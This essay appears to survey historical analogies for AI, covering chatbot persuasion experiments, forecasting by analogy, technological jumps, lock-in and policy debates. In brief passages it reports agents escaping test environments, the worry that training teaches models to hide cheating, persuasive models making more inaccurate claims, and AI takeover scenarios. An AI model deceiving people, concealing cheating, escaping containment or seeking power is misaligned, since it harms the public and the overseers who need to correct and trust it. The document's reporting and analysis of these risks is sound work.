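Unlike a radio speaker, a chatbot can reply to a sceptical listener's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much difference this makes with 76,977 British adults. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after chatting with one of 19 AI models, which were instructed to argue for one side. The experiments covered 707 issues. Conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved people's ratings by 9.4 points on average.

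Conversations with an AI model were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The most persuasive strategy was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. Fitting the argument to the person's age, politics and stated views added only about 0.4 points, so these experiments give little support to the common fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting their personal data. They didn't test a chatbot that someone has used for years, which would know far more about that person.

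The most persuasive models were less accurate. Claims by OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot designed for maximum persuasion would move people 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, because telling a model to make up facts did not make it more convincing. Perhaps a model makes more mistakes when it produces as many claims as it can.

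Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues, prepare for weeks and compete for prizes of up to £1,000. They also recruited professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion contest. The table shows how much each group shifted people's views, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

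| Persuader | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of the persuasion contest | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI probably won because of its speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote nearly 300 words in under a second. When the AI was limited to a debater's length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. People were also very poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

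Nazi radio backfired where listeners disagreed with it, but the chatbots persuaded many people who disagreed at first. Among people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% of those who talked to a chatbot ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a person. The radio and chatbot results are not directly comparable, since the chatbot experiments used ordinary policy questions rather than appeals to hatred. But they suggest that a conversation can persuade some people whom a broadcast would put off.

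### How long the effect lasts

Most of the change fades. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect remained a month later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the 2026 experiments, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had disappeared.

Suppose a campaign gets one voter in twenty to chat with its AI for a quarter of an hour, and each one's agreement with the campaign's position rises by 13 points. Average agreement across all voters then rises by about 0.65 points, of which only about 0.1 points remain months later. Participants in these experiments were paid, and few voters would spend that long arguing with a campaign's chatbot unpaid. Getting people's attention may therefore matter more than how persuasive the chatbot is.

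People listened to the radio every day. The closest equivalent today may be a general-purpose chatbot that people already consult about recipes, work and illness, and sometimes politics. Someone who asks the same chatbot for advice every day, and perhaps lets it make some of their decisions, could be exposed to its point of view hundreds of times a year. The effect of that repeated exposure is hard to judge from a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot.

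### Few suppliers or many?

More than 7,000 printing firms operated in over 300 European cities between 1454 and 1600, according to Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth*. When a firm's owner died early, the firm printed much less, but new firms entered the city and competition increased. No single printer could decide what Europe read. Today more than a billion people consult AI systems from a handful of companies, so control over AI looks more like control over German radio than over early printing.

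An AI company could influence politics even if every campaign had equal access to its models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company decides which positions its models will argue for. A model might argue brilliantly for lower taxes but only dully and cautiously for higher ones. Anyone in Germany with a radio could hear which side the stations favoured, but chatbot conversations are private, so a slight bias might go unnoticed unless somebody compared thousands of them.

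Companies can't fully control persuasive AI, however. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a much larger commercial model from the previous year. Such methods would make AI more like the printing press, because it would be harder for one company or government to control public opinion and easier for a modern Kramer to find an audience.

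### What people could gain

Cheap books let some people educate themselves who otherwise could not have. Thomas Platter, born in 1499, wandered across Europe without money and started formal schooling at 18. He learned Latin, worked as a rope maker in Zurich to pay for his books, taught himself Hebrew and Greek, and became a wealthy schoolmaster, professor and printer. A chatbot could help someone like Platter even more, because it can explain a passage of Greek as well as reproduce it. In *Closer to Language than Steam*, Fang, Tao and Li (2025) treat this as the main difference between AI and earlier inventions, since writing and printing stored and spread knowledge, while AI can also analyse it and produce more. They note that Socrates, in one of Plato's dialogues, worried that writing would weaken people's memories.

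Groups could make better decisions too. Machine-learning systems have already helped to forecast the spread of Zika and COVID-19, which gives health officials more time to act. Chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories, although in other experiments they have talked people into them. AI could also be a skilled advocate that small charities and local campaigns can afford. In one of the 2026 experiments, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7p. If every charity used such an advocate, though, much of the advantage would disappear.

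AI persuades mostly with facts, so people could come away from an argument with it better informed if its claims are more accurate than the leaflets, advertisements and speeches they would otherwise rely on. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Listeners could rarely tell the difference, so accuracy depends mostly on the companies that train the models and the organisations that use them.

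Readers faced a similar problem after Gutenberg. In the 16th and 17th centuries, many worried that presses were multiplying errors and producing more books than anyone could read, and scholars tried to help by compiling huge "universal libraries". Johns reviews a history by the Cambridge librarian David McKitterick, who argues that the benefits we now credit to Gutenberg arrived in full only over several centuries, and for cultural reasons at least as much as technical ones. AI companies could make their systems more accurate much sooner, but the experiments suggest users would have trouble noticing which companies had done so.

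## How much weight can a historical analogy bear?

People who compare AI to early printing expect thousands of competing voices, while those who compare it to German radio expect a few companies to shape opinion. Both are forecasting by analogy, and each analogy fits part of the evidence. Researchers have tested how often such forecasts come true, and historians have studied leaders who relied on them.

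### Testing forecasts by analogy

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, wrote short descriptions of eight real disputes, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay claim and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the details where necessary and listed three to six possible outcomes for each dispute. Some experts picked the outcome they expected. Others first listed similar cases, rated how similar each was, and noted which of the listed outcomes best matched what had happened in each case. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of the most similar case as that expert's forecast.

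| How the forecast was made | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Picking an outcome at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Experts who used analogies | 46% |
| Experts who thought of only one analogy | 38% |
| Experts who thought of two or more | 56% |
| Experts who thought of two or more and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Without a method, the experts did little better than chance. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that experts' high-confidence forecasts of conflicts were right 28% of the time and their low-confidence forecasts 41%. Experts also did worse when they predicted something different from what their own analogies implied. In those 22 cases, 25% of their predictions were right, while following the closest analogy would have given the right answer 45% of the time.

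The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts, and in the nurses' dispute unaided experts did better, by 73% to 57%. Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to methods at random, so the people who completed the longer questionnaire may have been more careful to begin with. Even with analogies, experts were wrong more than half the time. Forecasts about AI are probably harder, because nobody can write out a complete list of outcomes and nobody alive has direct experience of the Industrial Revolution.

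Still, asking for similar cases can bring out knowledge that people have but don't use. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team designing a school curriculum, and its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member how similar projects had gone. He said that about 40% of the teams had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

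### Munich, Korea and Vietnam

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson was deciding whether to fight a major war in Vietnam. Khong (2021), in *Beware of Munich*, quotes a note Johnson wrote to himself: "To give in = another Munich." At Munich in 1938, British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and a world war followed anyway. Johnson's generation concluded that giving way to an aggressor leads to a worse war later. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told Johnson that Vietnam was not another Munich. The United States lost the war, and more than 50,000 American soldiers and millions of Vietnamese died.

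Khong (1992) argues in *Analogies at War* that politicians use analogies to think, as well as to sell decisions they have already made, based on interviews with senior officials and declassified documents. On this account, Munich, the Korean War and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 shaped what American officials thought was at stake in Vietnam and whether they thought force would work.

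Korea and Vietnam were both in Asia, both had a communist north and a non-communist south, and American troops had saved South Korea from an invasion. These facts made Korea look like a close match for Vietnam, but American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that the major communist powers directed the war in Korea, whereas the war in Vietnam had local roots. An army can hold a front line against an invasion, but that does much less good when many of the enemy live among the people it is defending.

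Dien Bien Phu was the better guide. George Ball, a senior diplomat, warned that the United States could end up like France, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered with a memorandum on how America in 1965 differed from France in 1954. So officials could find differences when they disliked an analogy's conclusion.

The lesson of Munich also depends on a guess that Hitler would have stopped if Britain had stood firm. People who cite the Baruch Plan as a missed chance to prevent the nuclear arms race are making a similar guess. In one of the studies covered by *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Toby Ord makes the general point that history doesn't show what would have happened otherwise.

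According to Khong, specialists have found that historical analogies generally lead policymakers astray. That may be too harsh, because scholars have more reason to study disasters than successes. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy had in mind a recent book about how Europe's leaders stumbled into the First World War, and it seems to have made him more careful.

### How often does technology jump?

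Some forecasts about AI depend on whether it will improve smoothly or suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020) looked for sudden jumps in past technologies and measured each by how many years early it came. Suppose a record has been rising by two units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, so the new record came 95 years early.

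The group looked at 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. It found ten events that each put a trend at least a century ahead of schedule and clearly broke with its past. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in about 2650 BCE
- the *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship about five times as heavy as any before it
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
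- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a material that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier ones

Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

About a third of the trends contained at least one of the ten big jumps. That share overstates how common big jumps are, because AI Impacts mostly picked trends that looked likely to contain one. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its writer assumed that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or 8% of the 50.

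A technology's fame turned out to be a poor guide to whether it caused a sudden jump in progress. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. Not every jump mattered much, either. The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size, but it lost money for years, and it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship.

The size of a jump also depends on what people measure and what earlier trend they assume. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram, but they weren't clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if we assume that ships had been growing at a steady rate, but only 11 to 13 years early if we assume that their growth had been accelerating.

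The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic shows how smooth progress can cause a jump. Planes got faster every year after 1903, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When a plane did this in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone following the range and speed of planes could have predicted this. AI could affect a job just as suddenly if the tasks it can't yet do limit the gains from the tasks it can.

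Jumps may also be a warning of faster progress. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump, though Grace says this needs more checking.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study, image recognition and chess, had a jump of more than ten years. Mathematics in 2026 looks different, because by AI Impacts' arithmetic the solved problems that djbinder counted came more than 33 years ahead of schedule. It may be better to call this a change of pace, since it consisted of many results rather than a single event.

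### Too few cases, and mostly winners

Most historical analogies for AI draw on very few cases. For example, Jeffrey Ding's theory that nations rise by spreading technology widely fits three out of three industrial revolutions. But a pattern that holds only 37% of the time would fit all three cases about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). This calculation assumes that the cases are independent, and applying it to AI assumes that AI belongs with them.

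Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons provide only one case. Within that case, early work on AI looked to the 1940s, when scientists were trying to control a weapon that didn't yet exist, while more recent work often looks at later treaties and inspections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than scholars can study it.

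Officials can make this worse by stopping at the first case they find. Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Maine by comparing the site to the Welsh port of Milford Haven. Critics objected that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground near there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

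The cases people remember are also mostly successes. Steam, electricity and the computer are the standard precedents for AI because they transformed the economy. In the 1950s many people expected nuclear power to do the same, and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission spoke of electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power now supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity. A fair list of precedents for AI would include technologies that looked as promising as electricity did at the same stage and then disappointed.

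Reassuring lists of past upheavals have a similar problem. Makrehchi reviews seven, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that people eventually brought each one under control with new institutions. One of the seven is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. European states adapted to it, but the Aztec and Inca states were destroyed and most of their people died, so the conclusion depends on which societies the historian follows.

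### Matching on the surface

People are easily swayed by resemblances to past events that have no bearing on whether a policy would work. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked students what the United States should do about an invented foreign crisis. In one version refugees fled in boxcars, as in Europe in the 1940s, and in another they fled in small boats, as people had from Vietnam. Students who read the Second World War version were more willing to intervene.

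The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons includes both kinds of resemblance. People often note that Robert Oppenheimer came to regret his part in the bomb and that Geoffrey Hinton has expressed similar doubts about AI, but a scientist's regret doesn't determine what a technology can do. The resemblance between a nuclear chain reaction and an intelligence explosion is more useful. A chain reaction keeps going only if each split atom causes at least one more to split on average, and AI research can keep speeding itself up only if each round of improvement produces a large enough next one. Physicists could measure the average number of further splits in a reactor before they built a bomb, while AI researchers have only rough estimates of how much each round of improvement adds to the next.

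### One question, three answers

The choice of historical cases can determine the answer. Suppose we want to know how fast AI will spread, measured as the time it takes to reach half of its potential users. We can count from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Precedent | How long it took to reach half | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 36 years, from the first motors in factories (1883) to half of American factory power (about 1919) | 2058 |
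| Smartphones | 6 years, from the first iPhone (2007) to half of American adults (2013) | 2028 |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Under a year, from the first public doses (December 2020) to one dose for half the world's people | 2023 |

All three are new technologies that people found useful, and a determined advocate could defend any of them as the right analogy. The result also depends on which start date or example the advocate chooses. IBM sold a phone with a touchscreen and email in 1994, and counting from then gives smartphones 19 years instead of six. Someone who wanted vaccines to look slow could pick the measles vaccine, which came out in 1963 and by 1980 reached only about one in six of the world's infants.

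The vaccine forecast has already failed, since OpenAI's weekly users in September 2026 were about a seventh of the world's population. The other two forecasts can both be right because they measure different things. A person can try a chatbot as easily as a new phone, but a firm that rebuilds its work around AI is more like a factory owner taking down the old shafts. Covid vaccines spread fast because governments paid for them and pushed them in an emergency. If a war led governments to do the same with military AI, vaccines might become the best precedent.

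Even people who study forecasting can make this mistake. Green and Armstrong later applied their method to what they called the "global warming alarm movement". Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles to contextualize*, liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". The wording alone is a problem, because experts asked for past "alarms" will probably think of false ones. People don't usually call a warning an alarm once it has come true. Writers on AI do something similar when they ask for past "technology panics" or "extinctions of weaker species".

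### Is AI unlike everything before it?

Some people reject all of these precedents because AI can do research and act on its own, whereas no steam engine could design a better engine or decide where to lay the track. If they are right, a forecast based on earlier technologies leaves out the most important fact about AI.

The usual reply is that every major technology seemed unique at the time. When the first telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic in 1858, New York held a parade and enthusiasts predicted an end to war between nations. The cable failed within weeks, and later working cables did not bring peace. Orville Wright wrote that he and his brother had expected the aeroplane to make further wars practically impossible.

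This is a good reason to distrust grand predictions, but it doesn't show that AI is ordinary. The reply is itself an argument by analogy, and it has at least one clear counterexample, since people who said in 1945 that the atomic bomb was unlike any earlier explosive were right.

Every technology is unique in some way, so a difference weakens an analogy only if it affects the argument being made. The expectation that AI's gains will take decades depends on people doing the reorganising, and the expectation that workers will find new jobs depends on people learning new tasks better than machines do. AI that can do research and act on its own weakens both expectations. The warning from German radio still applies, because a company that controls a popular chatbot can slant its answers whether or not the chatbot can do research.

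How different AI is can also be measured to some extent. Makrehchi suggests five signs that AI has broken with the usual pattern:

- Simple trends stop predicting how well new models perform.
- AI substantially improves its own training or use without human oversight.
- Harm grows faster than audits and reporting can reduce it.
- Computing power, energy and data stop limiting progress.
- AI overwhelms schools, courts and labour markets within months, before they can adapt.

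The second sign is probably the closest to appearing, because Claude already leads some of Anthropic's AI research, though people still supervise it. The fourth looks far off, because chips are so scarce that phone prices are rising.

### A four-part test

Anyone who meets a historical analogy for AI can check it in four steps, the first two of which follow Paul Bartha's tests:

1. Name the mechanism that produced the outcome in the past.
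2. Check that the same mechanism operates with AI.
3. Look for cases where the mechanism was present and the outcome didn't follow.
4. Say what observation would count against the analogy.

Writers more often list similarities and differences, which is a good way to start but doesn't show which ones matter. A list for electricity might include these differences. Electricity needed a new network of wires, while AI uses the internet. Electricity loses power over long distances, while AI works almost equally well anywhere. Nobody gives electricity away, while many chatbots are free. And a hospital has no reason to check one power station's current against another's, but it might well want a second AI's opinion on a diagnosis.

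The wires and the free chatbots help explain why people tried AI so quickly. Power lost over distance doesn't affect how long a firm takes to reorganise, but the second opinion does, because checking takes firms time and money. Step 1 separates the useful items on the list from the rest.

The table applies the test to four common analogies.

| Analogy and forecast | Mechanism | Does it operate with AI? | Where it failed | What would count against the forecast |
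|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity: the gains will take decades | People have to rebuild workplaces before a new technology pays off | Partly. Firms still have to reorganise, but AI can do some of that work | Smartphones spread within years, because users had little to rebuild | Many firms outside software rebuild around AI within a few years, and national productivity growth rises sharply |
| Horses: human labour will lose its value | A machine that does the whole job more cheaply limits what the worker can earn | Not yet in most jobs, because people still do the parts AI can't | Railways took over long-distance transport but increased the demand for horses | AI learns new tasks as fast as people do, and wages still hold up |
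| The Spanish conquests: a small force could take over | Early victories bring allies, who help to win the next fight | Unclear. Rival groups might accept an AI's help, but no AI is known to have tried to win power this way | Montejo's early attempts in Yucatán, and Portugal's wars in Morocco | Capable AI systems reliably pass up chances to gain power, or rivals unite to stop one that tries |
| Nuclear deterrence: rivals will stop one another from building superintelligence | Each state expects ruin if it moves first | Weakly. Sabotage might only delay a project | American nuclear weapons did not stop the Soviet Union or China from building their own | A leading state races ahead and its rivals don't disable its projects |

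Deterrence is the weakest of the four analogies, because its mechanism applies poorly to AI and the closest historical cases had the opposite outcome. The comparison with horses has the clearest mechanism, but its forecast depends on a condition, and nobody knows when AI will meet it. The conquests support the claim that a weaker side can take over. This is a much smaller claim than the other three analogies are used to support, and the failed expeditions don't refute it.

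The electricity forecast should be the first that can be tested. Statistical agencies already publish productivity figures every quarter, and surveys can ask firms how much of their work they have reorganised. A few more years of this data could show whether the delay is shrinking. Direct evidence about the conquest analogy would come from an attempted takeover, so people have to judge it beforehand by its mechanism and by how AI systems behave in controlled tests.

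## How do analogies affect which risks and benefits come first?

An analogy can shape what people worry about even if it leads to poor forecasts. A government that thinks of AI as electricity will worry about slow adoption, and one that thinks of it as the atomic bomb will worry about who else has it. Many people reason more simply that AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, so influencing AI must be one of the best ways to influence the future.

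Garfinkel disputed that conclusion in the 2018 talk about the Englishman in 1780. People have leverage only if more than one outcome is possible, the outcome will last, and they can tell in advance which one is better. The wheel, steel, steam and electricity all changed the world, but it's hard to think of anything an early user could have done that would predictably make life better now. If the Englishman had paid for a better steam engine, he would probably have sped up by a few years a change that was coming anyway.

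He might have done more good by ignoring engines and opposing the slave trade. Quakers petitioned Parliament against it in 1783, and Parliament banned it in 1807. The campaigners knew which outcome was better, and the ban has lasted. They had influence because Parliament could have decided either way, which had little to do with the size of the economic change around them.

### Three reasons to act early

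Garfinkel considered three reasons why people might have more leverage over AI than they had over steam: instability, lock-in and accidents.

Instability is the risk that competition over AI could lead to war or collapse. One great power might overtake another, new weapons might favour the attacker, or leaders might misjudge what their rivals' systems could do. Garfinkel found this plausible but had two doubts. Hardly anyone had studied whether AI would make war more likely, and even a mid-sized war might not matter to people centuries later. He admitted that the second doubt was somewhat callous. It is also debatable, since the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 was mid-sized and created a united Germany, though nobody could have foreseen all that followed.

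Researchers have since studied the question a good deal, for example by modelling races between states, so the first doubt is now weaker. But they haven't established whether AI makes a great war more likely.

In 2018 the argument from accidents came mostly from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and essays by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the standard story, one AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other. Its owner gives it a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and it takes over the world's resources to make them. Ben Garfinkel saw no good reason to expect such a jump. He also noted that developers usually shape a system's behaviour while it is becoming more capable, rather than giving it a goal once it is built. And if machines can learn to recognise faces, which nobody can define precisely, they might learn what people want too. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel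 on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he added that if AI improved gradually, people would probably see small failures before disastrous ones.

Much of this has proved correct. Chatbots understand ordinary requests well, and progress has come from many models at several companies. Small failures did come first, such as the agents' escapes from test environments in 2026.

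But the worry has changed. Paul Christiano now fears that training teaches models to hide their cheating, which would make small failures a less useful warning. In 2018 Garfinkel recommended Christiano's writing to people who wanted reasons to doubt a sudden jump, but Christiano's forecast of a takeover doesn't depend on one.

Garfinkel also warned about what he called justification drift. If people stay equally worried about AI while their reasons keep changing, they may be looking for reasons to support a conclusion they already hold. The reasons have changed, so the warning applies. However, the newer argument draws on behaviour that developers have seen, while the paperclip story was a thought experiment.

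### What has lasted, and who could have foreseen it

Garfinkel was most sceptical about lock-in. He thought history has few examples of decisions that lasted for centuries, and even fewer where people at the time could have known which choice was better. He mentioned religions, the American constitution and the outcome of the Second World War.

Religions have lasted longest. In 325 the emperor Constantine summoned Christian bishops to Nicaea to settle a dispute about the nature of Christ, and most churches still use a version of the creed they agreed on. But the bishops could not have known what later Christians would do, and agreeing on a text did not settle how people would behave. In the United States before the Civil War, slaveholders and abolitionists quoted the same Bible against each other.

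The delegates who wrote the American constitution in 1787 gave every state two senators, which satisfied the small states, and provided that no state could lose its equal vote without its consent. In 1790 the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest. Today the largest has nearly 70 times as many, and the rule still stands. Most constitutions are much less durable. The political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated that half of all national constitutions since 1789 would last no more than 19 years.

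The Second World War is the best example of a lasting outcome that people could judge in advance, since many people in 1940 knew which side's victory would be better. The main victors gave themselves permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council, with a veto over changes to the rules, and those five seats still exist. But 80 years is short compared with the history of a religion, and the Soviet Union, one of the victors, broke up in 1991.

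In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that religions and constitutions survive partly because people can copy the texts exactly. Rulers have never been able to copy loyal supporters, but AI might make that possible. Two countries might also program their automated armies to enforce a treaty forever, even if both governments later regretted signing it. Copied AI systems might not reinterpret their instructions the way priests and judges have always reinterpreted old texts.

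This is a good answer to the point that lock-in has been rare, because AI could remove one of the reasons it was rare. It doesn't help us decide what to lock in. If a government in 1800 had been able to fix its values permanently, women would still not be able to vote. Garfinkel also thought that truly irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely soon, and nothing since has clearly contradicted him.

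### Decisions that can't wait

If AI becomes much more capable than people, it might seem best to concentrate on making it safe and let it solve the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree for some problems. For example, searching for drugs by hand is less worthwhile if AI will soon do it much faster. But they argue that people can't leave every decision until later, for several reasons:

- Someone could use fairly capable AI to seize a country before anyone builds superintelligence. Nobody could then ask a later system to restore the old government, because the person who seized power would control that system.
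- Early rules can last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last such agreement had lasted nearly 60 years.
- Treaties take years to negotiate, and leaders often stay in office for years. If the transition takes only a year or two, the people in charge at the start will probably still be in charge at the end.
- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win.

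To illustrate the last reason, suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of building superintelligence first, and the winner would control everything. They could agree now that the winner will leave the loser 20%. Each side's average share is 50% with or without the deal, but a country with nothing gains more from its first 20% than a country with 80% gains from another 20%. If we measure the value of a share by its square root, the gamble is worth 0.5 × √1 = 0.5 to each side, and the deal is worth 0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2, or about 0.67. Both sides should therefore sign. But the winner would have a reason to break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible would be very hard.

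Some of their proposals also avoid Garfinkel's problem of knowing what to lock in. For instance, they suggest that countries could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems for now. Countries could sign this agreement without knowing the right way to govern space, because it leaves that choice open.

Their case for hurrying depends on fast change. If AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, people can correct many early mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Claude did about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026. That is a different measure at a single company, but it suggests there may be little time left to agree on a sign.

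### Electricity, the bomb and the factory

The journalist Derek Thompson argues in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that the most urgent disputes about AI policy are really about whether AI is a normal technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is, in the way electricity was, and *AI as Normal Technology* sets out the policies they think follow from that view.

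They mainly recommend resilience, the ability to limit harm when something goes wrong. Measures to build it include early-warning systems, accident reports, whistleblower protection and better defences for the systems attackers would target. They oppose most attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as requiring licences to build it or banning models that anyone can download. They argue that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and that depending on a few models would create new dangers. In the 2000s, worms spread quickly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a widely used AI model could likewise affect every product built on it.

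They also want governments to help people adopt AI. Regulation can do this. A 2000 US law made electronic signatures valid, which helped online commerce, and clear rules in 2016 led to a rapid rise in the use of small drones. Governments could also train workers, publish more data, strengthen safety nets, and tax AI companies to support journalism and the arts.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor are skeptical of drastic measures. They ask for stronger justification when a measure acts on harm that hasn't happened, restricts people who wouldn't cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They cite encryption as a precedent. The American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and investigated a programmer who had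 released his own program. Courts and later governments removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking.

METR's figures on software flaws partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, because attacks have grown much more slowly than discoveries of flaws. Biology may be different, because a company can repair a program in a day but nobody can repair the human immune system that quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. They also accept that some of their policies, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend pursuing those policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

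A policy can also be right when the analogy behind it is wrong. The blogger oliviahelens rejects the comparison with past technologies but thinks many of the conclusions drawn from it may be correct because AI is so unusual. In her view, AI's dangers make it more important not to slow down the people who build defences.

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons usually propose limits and inspections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* covers proposals based on nuclear power as well as weapons. Some scholars want AI developers to show that the risk of an accident is below a set level, report near misses, and insure themselves against disasters, as nuclear operators do. Cullen O'Keefe modelled his "Chips for Peace" proposal on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Member countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and restrict chip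 supplies to countries that stayed out.

Limiting a technology can cause harm that is easy to overlook. After the accident at Fukushima in 2011, Germany closed nuclear plants early and burned more coal. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Someone who thinks of AI only as a weapon could miss similar harms, such as patients who die waiting for a treatment that AI could have found.

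Comparing AI to early factories leads people to focus on labour law and redistribution. Narayanan and Kapoor make this comparison and argue that if AI is a normal technology, job losses and inequality are more important risks than an AI takeover. Labour law mostly helps people whom employers still need. That may be why MacAskill and Moorhouse want AI researchers to organise soon and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They expect researchers to lose most of their influence once AI can do their jobs.

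| Comparison | Policies that come first | Benefits that people tend to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Resilience, training, wide adoption | Cures and inventions from AI that does research, which electricity could not do |
| Nuclear weapons | Limits, inspection, few owners | Everyday uses, and help with reaching agreements |
| Early factories | Labour law, safety nets, taxes on owners | Gains for people outside work, such as patients and children |
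| Vaccines and clean water | Fast, cheap delivery to everyone | Few, but people may overlook harms that appear later |

Help with agreements is probably the least familiar benefit in the table. Rivals often fail to make a deal because each would have to reveal a secret first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could give their secrets to AI negotiators, which would announce only the final terms and forget everything else.

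### Harm during the transition

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that farming and industry harmed most of the people they affected at first, though later generations gained enormously. Early farmers had worse health than the hunter-gatherers before them, and the essay estimates that farming's harmful phase lasted about 10,000 years. Industry's lasted closer to a century. In Manchester around 1840, life expectancy at birth was about 25 years, compared with about 41 in England and Wales as a whole.

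The essay recognises exceptions, including vaccines, sanitation, refrigerators and washing machines, which helped people almost immediately. It suggests that the dangerous technologies are those that change production or coordination, because powerful groups tend to benefit from them first. AI could be both kinds of technology, since the same system might design vaccines and replace the workers who make them.

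Some of the evidence is weak. To look beyond farming and industry, the essay reports asking ChatGPT whether other great inventions had been bad for people at first, and admits that this was a leading question. One reader replied that electricity and telecommunications brought quick benefits with fewer harms. The objection is still strong against anyone who takes "normal" to mean "safe", but Narayanan and Kapoor don't, since they also cite the harsh conditions of the Industrial Revolution.

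The disagreement affects whose interests come first. Someone who thinks mainly of future generations could accept a few terrible decades if the long-run gains were large enough. People living through those decades may reasonably object, and would put protecting people during the transition ahead of faster growth.

### Do comparisons change people's minds?

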